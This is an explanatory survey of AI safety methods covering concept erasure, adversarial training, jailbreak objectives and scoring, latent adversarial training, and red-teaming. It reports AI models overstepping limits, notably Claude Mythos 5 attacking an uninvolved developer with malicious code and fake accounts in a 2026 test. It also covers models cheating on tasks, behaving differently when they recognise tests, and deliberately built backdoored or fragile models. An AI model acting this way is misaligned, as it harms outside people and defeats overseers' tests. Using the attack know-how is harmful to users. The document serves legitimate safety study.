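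### Erasing a signal to learn what it does

Researchers also use erasure as a diagnostic. They remove a signal, remove random directions for comparison, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer. In LLaMA 7B, an open language model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24 because it damaged more unrelated information, so using it alone would have overstated how much parts of speech matter.

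An obvious target for erasure in safety research is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which linear classifiers used a model's activations to distinguish test-like contexts from ordinary ones. It also cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who found that altering the representation of evaluation awareness changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. Barez and colleagues suggest that removing a model's knowledge of its own situation could reveal misbehaviour it would otherwise hide.

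If behaviour changes after an erasure but not after the random control, the signal probably mattered. No change is harder to interpret. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, explains that a cue can become almost unreadable to a linear classifier and still affect the decision, because later parts of the network may use a non-linear trace of it. A safety team that erased evaluation awareness linearly and saw the same good behaviour could therefore wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

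### Knowledge removal and the 2019 warning

Some safety papers instead use "concept erasure" to mean removing dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) train a model to treat texts on bioweapons as a novice would. They compare the probabilities the model gives a text when a prefix describes an expert and when it describes a novice, and shift its predictions towards the novice's. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, this cut the WMDP biology score from 71.3 to 32.2 per cent, while the score on the general MMLU exam fell only from 63.7 to 61.6. RMU left the biology score at 46.2 per cent in the same comparison.

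This method does not guarantee linear guardedness, but Gandikota and colleagues use classifiers on internal activations as one sign that the knowledge is gone. The fairness results are a reason to be cautious about such tests, since the failure of one kind of reader is little evidence that others will fail. The paper's review of related work covers unlearning and the erasure of concepts from image generators, but none of the fairness research. Here, safety research seems to have borrowed the name "concept erasure" more than the method.

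Other safety papers have only partly taken up Gonen and Goldberg's warning. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (2025) notes that INLP handles only linearly encoded concepts and that perfect erasure often makes a model less useful. *MPSelectTune* (2026), which trains language models to unlearn concepts, names LEACE and similar methods as predecessors but criticises them for being limited to certain sizes and types of model. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) does say that erasure is often shallow, citing studies that recovered knowledge by prompting or fine-tuning, including Deeb and Roger's. These few papers suggest that safety researchers learned the difference between hiding a concept and removing it mostly from their own failures, several years after fairness researchers had measured it.

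### Naming the reader

Guarding against non-linear readers as well has proved difficult. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) stopped particular non-linear readers, but the protection did not carry over to different ones. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no general solution is practical without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, because in the worst case a representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

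*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) has since proved that a representation can resist all readers and keep all other information under ideal conditions, including full statistical independence from the attribute. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) reports the best results so far on non-linear erasure, in tests across 119 text and image settings. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) also reports robustness to non-linear readers, and measures how much useful information is lost as erasure becomes more thorough.

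Linear methods have some experimental support as well as theoretical support. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that a linear eraser reduced bias even in deep non-linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues argue that neural networks seem to store many features along linear directions, so removing those directions may take away much of what the later layers use. Nadaf's result during fine-tuning is consistent with this, but it comes from particular models and may not hold for others.

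The better argument for concept erasure is that a guarantee against a limited class of readers is useful as long as its makers name the class, as the papers on INLP and LEACE both do. A bank that makes loan decisions with a linear classifier knows which reader it has to guard against, and can check each group of applicants separately. It would lose the guarantee if it replaced the classifier with a neural network, even with the same edited data. When someone edits the middle layers of a language model, the later layers that read the result are already non-linear.

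## Adversarial training: from small image changes to open-ended prompts

Like concept erasure, which guards against a stated class of readers, *adversarial training* guards against a stated class of changes to a model's input. During training, a program repeatedly attacks the model, and the model learns from the inputs that fooled it. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where the allowed changes were easy to define. Researchers now use it on chatbots, where the allowed changes are harder to define.

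### Small changes to images

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave alignment researchers a typical example in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A classifier recognises a photograph of a tabby cat with 88 per cent confidence. An attacker changes the pixels so slightly that people see the same cat, but the classifier now labels it guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. The attacker finds this change with the same procedure that trains the model, but adjusts the pixels to raise the loss instead of adjusting the weights to lower it.

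In the usual threat model, the attacker has white-box access to the classifier and may change each pixel of a correctly labelled image by a small amount.

With the customary limit for CIFAR-10 in place of the set S, the training objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is

min over θ of E [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

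The attacker picks the change δ, within a size limit, that most raises the loss L on an image x with correct label y. The change has one entry δᵢ for each pixel value. Training adjusts the weights θ to keep this loss low on average. If the size limit were zero, this would be ordinary training.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so researchers approximate it with *projected gradient descent*. Starting from a random point within the limit, the program repeats

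x ← clip(x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x))

The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which to shift each pixel value to raise the loss, and α is the size of the shift. The clip step pulls back any value that has gone past the limit. It is common to repeat both steps ten times per training image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training step then takes nine times as much compute as usual.

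If the loss is low for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. In practice, this guarantee depends on whether the approximation comes close to the true maximum loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model trained this way would resist any attack that relies on gradients. Their CIFAR-10 model labelled 46 per cent of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

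### Attackers who do not need small changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a product or service where a real attacker would have to make an altered input that people could not tell from the original. They found no compelling case, although well over fifty recent papers on defences had used this kind of restriction.

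Some attackers don't need to stay within a limit on how much each pixel of an image may change. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture. A spammer can compose an image from scratch, so it doesn't have to resemble an original. An attacker who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing any machine learning. The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many pixel values by far more than the limit allows.

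Gilmer and colleagues accept that there may be other reasons to study small changes, and object only to presenting the results as security. Carlini and colleagues defend the simple threat model by arguing that a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against realistic attackers. That argument justifies using the threat model to reject bad defences, but not giving up much accuracy for a good score. Adversarial training lowers accuracy considerably, as Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* by comparing adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. For 41 CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel had an ordinary model of exactly the same architecture to compare, and the adversarially trained versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

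### Progress on CIFAR-10

In the talk, Carlini said that researchers in the field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose steadily until 2020, and the trend suggested it would reach about 90 per cent within a few years, but it levelled off.

Weak testing also persisted, as Carlini showed with a defence from a leading computer security conference. The defence's classifier was right on 92 per cent of ordinary images. When he ran the attack that came with the code, accuracy rose to 100 per cent on the images tested. An attack should not improve the classifier, so he changed one character to make the attack move in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

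The record has since risen slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues raised it from 71 to 74 per cent in 2024. By July 2026 the highest figure that Bunzel found on RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard, was 75.28 per cent. That model uses Amini and colleagues' *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. It labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model.

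Part of the remaining gap comes from the test itself. Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results, which levels off near 90 per cent. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that people would also score around 90 per cent on the full test. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted.

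The human study was small, but it suggests that the success criterion is flawed. The limit of 8/255 was supposed to keep an image's true label fixed, but attacks on a robust classifier sometimes change the label while staying within that limit. The benchmark then counts a sensible answer as an error. Carlini had told his audience that any five-year-old could solve the problem, but that seems to be true of only about nine images in ten.

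### What does not carry over to language models

Almost every term in the training objective loses its meaning when the model is a chatbot.

A chatbot user can type anything, so the set of allowed changes would have to include every possible text. On images, an attacker without a limit can replace the cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to say "dog". A chatbot should withhold bomb instructions whatever the prompt, so its defender cannot rule out any input as unfair. Researchers also lose a way to spot faulty tests. If an image defence survived an unlimited attack, they knew the test was wrong, because such an attack should always succeed. Leo Schwinn and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limit and no special defence.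 A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

Open-ended prompts also have no single correct label y. A request can have many acceptable answers and many harmful ones, and people disagree about which are which. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a robustness failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid it. A poor score may then reflect a design choice rather than a successful attack.

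The loss is even harder to define. Carlini asked what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function would not be enough, because an automated attack needs a measure that improves gradually as the attack gets closer to success.

Text also consists of separate tokens. An attacker can make a pixel 3 per cent brighter but cannot change a word by 3 per cent, so the program has to try substitutions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known search method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries to find a string of just 20 tokens.

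Finally, the defense has to protect a whole conversation instead of one image. An attacker can read each reply before writing the next message, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. Schwinn and colleagues cite a study of multi-turn jailbreaks in which people still did better than automated attacks.

Text might be easier to defend than images. A thousand-word prompt offers far fewer possibilities than a million continuously varying pixel values, as Carlini acknowledged when an audience member raised the point. He was more worried about evaluation, because he could tell within two days whether an image defence worked but did not think anyone could do the same for a language model.

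### Agreement as a stand-in for harm

Without a formula for harm, researchers used something they could calculate. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, considered maximising the probability of one particular harmful answer. They rejected this because many other answers would serve an attacker equally well, and because they wanted a single attack that worked for many requests. Their program instead looks for text that makes the model start its reply with agreement, such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". It minimises

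−log P(t | p)

where p is the prompt with the added text and t is the agreeable opening. The value falls as the opening becomes more likely. The opening also repeats the request, because otherwise the program could get a "sure" by changing the subject and asking for a joke.

Zou and colleagues expected that a model which began with "Sure, here is" would usually go on to give the harmful content, and it often did. But the measure covers only this opening. A model may still give the same instructions after a different first sentence, so a defence can do well on the measure without being safe.

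Researchers took a similar shortcut when scoring attacks. Many counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained no refusal, and some checked for refusals by searching for stock phrases. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) doubted the resulting success rates. They tried to reproduce an earlier paper's result, a 43 per cent success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got replies that were mostly empty or incoherent.

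Five people rated 1,361 replies to prompts that used 17 jailbreak methods, and their ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scoring the replies by searching for refusal phrases gave scores 0.48 higher on average than the human ratings. It also ranked the methods badly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation between its ranking and the human one was −0.39, so a researcher who relied on it would have tended to prefer the less effective jailbreaks.

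The explanation is that a useful reply requires both willingness and ability, and jailbreaks often reduce ability. Souly and colleagues tested this on Dolphin, a model without safety training, which answers harmful requests anyway. The jailbreaks that were best at getting other models to stop refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. The paper's own measure, StrongREJECT, therefore takes quality into account:

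score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A language model assigns all three. Its scores were on average only 0.01 higher than the human ones.

Even after these corrections, the chatbots are still unsafe. Most of the 37 jailbreaks in a larger test scored poorly, but an attacker who picked the best one for each request would have averaged at least 0.95 on all three models tested. The exaggeration concerned individual methods, but it could still mislead defenders, who might get credit for blocking an attack that never produced anything useful.

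### Adversarial training on internal activations

One way round the problem of separate tokens is to attack the model's activations, which vary continuously. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied this idea to language models of up to 7 billion weights. *Latent adversarial training* splits the model into a first part f, which turns a prompt x into activations, and a second part g, which turns those activations into a reply. A version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the objective

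min over θ of max over δ, with ‖δ‖ < 6, of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]

where y is a harmless reply to the prompt and ỹ a harmful one. The attacking program looks for a change δ to the activations that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training then adjusts the weights to do the opposite.

This objective is very close to the one for images, with a prepared harmless reply in place of the correct label and a limit on the length of δ in place of the limit on pixels. The pixel limit had at least a rough meaning, because people could look at the altered image. A limit of 6 on activations does not correspond to anything a user can or cannot type, and a cleverly worded prompt might move the activations much further. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose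 their limits by trying different values.

Their results were good against standard attacks. The table shows how often several attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct, an open chatbot, before further training, after extra refusal training, and after refusal training combined with attacks on the activations, including those of the input layer.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With attacks on activations |
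|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Automated search for added text | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus automated search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The score on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 63.8 to 61.3 per cent. On an older Llama model, the method used over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defence trained on text attacks, and did as well or better on all but one measure.

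The true success rates may be even lower than those in the table. Sheshadri and colleagues measured success with StrongREJECT, but when they read the replies, they found that in some cases most of the recorded successes might be false. StrongREJECT's scores agreed closely with human ratings in 2024, but evidently not for every new model. However, low rates against a list of known attacks did not mean that the model was secure, because Sheshadri and colleagues jailbroke their own model by hand.

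Changes to activations may be more useful when nobody knows what input to look for. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Ordinary adversarial training could strengthen the backdoor. Attacking the activations lets a developer look for the bad behaviour without first finding the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this method removed backdoors more effectively than fine-tuning alone. The developer still needs at least a vague description of the bad behaviour.

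### Defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that a third party hides in text the model will read. They used adaptive attackers with no tight limit on computing power. The attacks used automated search, a second model trained to write prompts, and human testers. In the original evaluations of most of the defences, almost no attacks had succeeded. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

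Three of the defences had trained the model on examples of attacks. One of these, MetaSecAlign, let through 2 per cent of a fixed set of prompt injections but 96 per cent of the adapted ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that, as in image research, training on a fixed collection of attacks does not protect against new ones. In their view, training helps only if it searches for new attacks as it goes, as Mądry and colleagues' method does, and then only against the kind of attack it searches for. Latent adversarial training searches in this way, but it was not among the 12 defences, and its attacks are changes to activations, which users cannot make directly.

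According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers initially treated attacks on chatbots like attacks on image classifiers. Simple gradient methods had worked better than human attackers on images, so researchers built similar tools for text. These tools were slow and unreliable, and skilled people regularly outperformed them. Many evaluations still used them with default settings, or used lists of old jailbreaks. Researchers had thus kept a method suited to images but dropped the requirement to test against an attacker who adapts to the defense, which still applied to text.

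Defences that fail this test can still have some use. For example, Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as one layer of protection that stops unsophisticated attackers, although adapted attacks got past all four filters they tested.

### Smaller objectives

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should stop trying to solve the whole problem in every paper. Some studies could use narrow tasks with clear answers, such as whether a model can be made to produce slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than harm in general. Others could measure attacks separately from alignment. For example, a developer might train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to a hidden phrase, then challenge attackers to extract the key. Everyone would know that a successful input exists, so a failed search would show that the attack was weak.

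Carlini had used similar reasoning in his 2023 slides, *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?* When attacks on a chatbot failed, either the attacks were bad or the alignment had worked. To find out which, he proposed test cases that brute force could solve, so that the correct result was known. Schwinn and colleagues add practical recommendations, including open models that do not change between studies, shared code and public leaderboards.

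They also give arguments against their proposal. Real attackers face a system with filters and monitoring, and may bypass the model altogether. Image defences that did well against small pixel changes failed against simple colour changes. Another team found that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading chatbots. People discovered this themselves, rather than through automated attacks on a tidy benchmark. Models may also improve so quickly that results on simplified problems soon become irrelevant.

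The first of these objections is the most serious, because it repeats what Gilmer and colleagues said about images. CIFAR-10 already had a clear objective, a fixed dataset and a public leaderboard, and researchers spent years studying an attacker whom nobody could find in practice. Schwinn and colleagues call their approach complementary to realistic testing, and it is sensible on those terms because the hidden-key test can improve the attack methods that realistic tests need. The test would become misleading if developers cited a good score as evidence that a model was safe.

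In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues thought that independent researchers were unlikely to break language model defences in large numbers, as they had with more than 50 image defences, because the attacks took too much computing and effort. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published results on 12 defences that cast doubt on this prediction. But many of Nasr's team worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the attacks may still take too much computing and effort for university researchers.

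## Red-teaming: from an outside attacker to a system that may know it is tested

*Red-teaming* is the search for a system's failures by playing the adversary. Its main product is a list of the failures found, whereas adversarial training attacks a model to change it. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) describes the purpose of red-teaming as adopting an adversarial mindset to find weaknesses and security vulnerabilities, and distinguishes it from conventional evaluations of trustworthiness and bias. A conventional evaluation tests every system on the same fixed cases, but a red team can choose its next attempt after seeing how the last one failed.

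### From war games to computer networks

The name comes from American war games during the Cold War, in which some officers played the Soviet side, the red team, and tried to defeat their colleagues' plans. In the 1970s, the US military applied the idea to computer security by having teams of specialists try to break into its own computers. Companies later hired outsiders to do the same to their networks.

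Red-teaming works well for a network because of several assumptions that rarely need stating. The attacker is an outsider, so a hired team can stand in for a real attacker. The network responds to a tester as it would to a thief. The testers and the network's owner can agree beforehand on what counts as a breach, such as reading a certain file without permission. Once the team reports a flaw, a programmer can usually fix it without affecting much else.

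### People and models as attackers

The last two assumptions were hard to maintain for language models from the start. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early effort at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The researchers asked people to talk to a chatbot and get it to say something harmful, and published the resulting 38,961 attacks. They tested models of three sizes, from 2.7 to 52 billion weights, and four types: a plain language model, one with a prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that wrote several answers and returned the least harmful, and one trained on human feedback. Larger models were harder to attack if they were trained on human feedback, but size made no clear difference for the other types.

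The people involved largely decided for themselves what counted as harmful, and much of the paper covers instructions, statistics and sources of uncertainty. The results also depend on how skilled and persistent these attackers were, which matters less when the breach is a stolen file.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced human attackers with a second model. It wrote questions for a chatbot with 280 billion weights, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. Prompting alone produced half a million questions, 3.7 per cent of which drew an offensive reply. They also trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier flagged an answer and penalising it for drifting too far from its original way of writing. With a weak penalty, more than 40 per cent of its questions drew offensive replies, but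 the questions became much more alike.

Automation made attacks easier to produce, but it also meant that a breach was whatever the classifier flagged. Developers then commonly used the failures they found as new training data. This resembles patching a network, except that a model has no separate line of code to fix for each flaw. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that training on a fixed collection of attacks does little against new ones.

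### Vague aims and missing pass marks

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) compares red-teaming exercises in the AI industry and surveys the research literature. The exercises often had a vague purpose, and they differed in what was tested, who did the testing, what resources the testers had, and what decisions followed. Feffer and colleagues warned that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

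A developer can truthfully report that experts red-teamed a model for weeks, but unless it states the aim, readers cannot tell what would have counted as failing. Researchers were still working on the criteria for passing in November 2026, when *What Counts as Attack Success?* addressed how to evaluate harmfulness in red-teaming.

Some developers have become more explicit about their threat models. Anthropic's (2026) risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on the threat model, with specific pathways by which a misaligned model might do harm. Three days after the report's date, the company revised it to clarify that red-teaming had covered only one key component of its monitoring system. The company could make this correction only because the report specifies what the red team was attacking.

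Government testers now also examine models before release, treating the model itself as a possible adversary. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published the results of one such test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. Testers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it attacked anyone outside the exercise. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

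### The rule of three

A red team that finds a failure has proved that the system can fail. A team that finds none has proved much less, and a short calculation shows how much less even under ideal conditions. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time, set

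(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, this gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 trials can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A service that handles a million conversations a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily at that rate. The tester would need three million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million.

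The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both. Attackers break the first condition because they choose their inputs. Perez and colleagues measured both rates, 3.7 per cent and over 40 per cent, on the same chatbot, and only the source of the questions differed.

Using a red team's attempts as the trials does not solve this, because the attempts build on each other and so are not independent. A team that tries one idea in 3,000 wordings may learn little more than it would from a few dozen. A clean result from skilled attackers is probably worth more than a clean result on random questions, but no formula converts it into a failure rate.

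### The July 2026 incident

The second condition is that a system behaves the same in testing and in use. This was safe to assume for a computer network, but a July 2026 test by AISI shows that the assumption has become complicated for language models.

UK AISI wanted to know whether people could misuse new models for cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran the models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for the most serious. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it tried to reach the data through the software of a real, uninvolved developer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that the model submitted malicious code to the developer's project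 and created fake accounts to press for its acceptance. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

The institute's threat model assumed that the adversary was a person using the model as a weapon. The red team had to find out what the model could do, but it had too few safeguards in place to contain a model that chose its own targets.

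During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while a program without internet access imitated the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

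With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when Järviniemi and colleagues asked just whether the developer was real.

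This result is discouraging for red-teaming. A tester who interviewed Mythos 5 about the rules would have found that it understood them, but would have learned little about what it does in the middle of a long task.

The model's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were often bad. For example, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the developer must be an AI, but a human programmer who uses such assistants would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that all of them favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this *motivated reasoning* and suspect it is caused by training that rewards finishing tasks, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to settle the question.

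### Clean results with different meanings

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises, each with a defined target. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, for runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

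| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
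| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have a perfect score of zero. But GPT-5.5's score partly reflects how hard it was to attack in these exercises. It mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, such as trouble setting up an account, so it might well attack where this is easier.

The zeros also don't rule out a low failure rate. By the rule of three, no failures in 100 exercises would put the rate below about 3 per cent if the exercises were independent samples of real situations. The 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 implies that the institute ran each exercise several times, but repeating an exercise adds less information than running a new one.

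The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also considered far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say that they cannot confidently credit better alignment for the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether improved training or recognition of the test better explains the improvement. The simulated exercises cannot settle the disagreement, because both explanations predict the same low scores.

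### How recognising a test changes behaviour

Models from many developers now recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in real use, so the test understates the risk. If it instead treats its surroundings as fake, it may also treat an attack as harmless, and the test may overstate the risk. In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated, which makes its 32 per cent figure in the table hard to interpret.

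Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. The July incident is a good argument for this, since Mythos 5 said that real people were part of a simulation. Models can also have good reason to believe wrongly that they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error in the set-up connected it to the internet.

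OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares how models behave in tests and in real use. It covers long tasks in which a model meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas people usually fear that models will do better when tested. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the description was correct.

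*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a statement that the benchmark measured agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. The post describes these findings as very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task. Because the statement revealed the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence, the drop is consistent with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose is what matters.

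Recognizing a test can make a model behave better or worse, so the error in a measured failure rate may differ in size and even direction from one model to the next. Testers therefore can't just treat the measured rate as a minimum and add a margin, and the rule of three doesn't account for this error.

### The same answers from different weights

Even a model that behaves identically in tests and in use may change later, because companies often update their models and customers fine-tune them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee how a model will behave after even one training step.

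A toy example shows why. Two models both compute f(x) = a·b·x. In the first, a and b are both 1. In the second, a is 10 and b is 0.1. Both return x for every input, so nobody can tell them apart from their outputs. Each model is then trained for one step on the input x = 1. The step replaces a with a − s·b and b with b − s·a, where s is the learning rate multiplied by the slope of the loss. With s = 0.01, a and b in the first model both become 0.99, and it returns about 0.98x. In the second, a becomes 9.999 and b becomes 0, so it returns 0 for every input.

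The proof uses the same trick with matrices. If two successive layers multiply their input by W₁ and then W₂, one can replace these matrices with AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. A and its inverse cancel, so the outputs do not change, but the next training step has a different effect. Bakman and colleagues show that if a network has enough spare weights, one can choose A so that a single training step on harmless data makes the network give a forbidden answer picked in advance. The number of forbidden answers that a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to the number of spare weights.

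They then built such models by training instead of using the matrix trick. The training rewarded Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, for refusing harmful requests at first but answering them after one further training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows the share of safe replies to AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests, before and after a single training step on various harmless data.

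| Data for the single step | Ordinary model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| The same 32 Alpaca instructions | 0.973 | 0.085 |
| Other Alpaca instructions | 0.973 | 0.094 |
| Dolly, another set of instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 |
| GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems | 0.975 | 0.923 |

Before the update, a tester would have passed both models. The same procedure worked for unlearning. Before the update, a fragile model scored 0 on the facts it was supposed to have forgotten, and after the update it scored 1.

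The effect largely disappeared when the update used mathematics problems, and the procedure failed at a learning rate ten times smaller. More importantly, Bakman and colleagues built in the fragility deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces it. The theorem shows that black-box tests cannot rule out such a model, but not that one is likely. The ordinary models in the experiment stayed safe after every update in the table.

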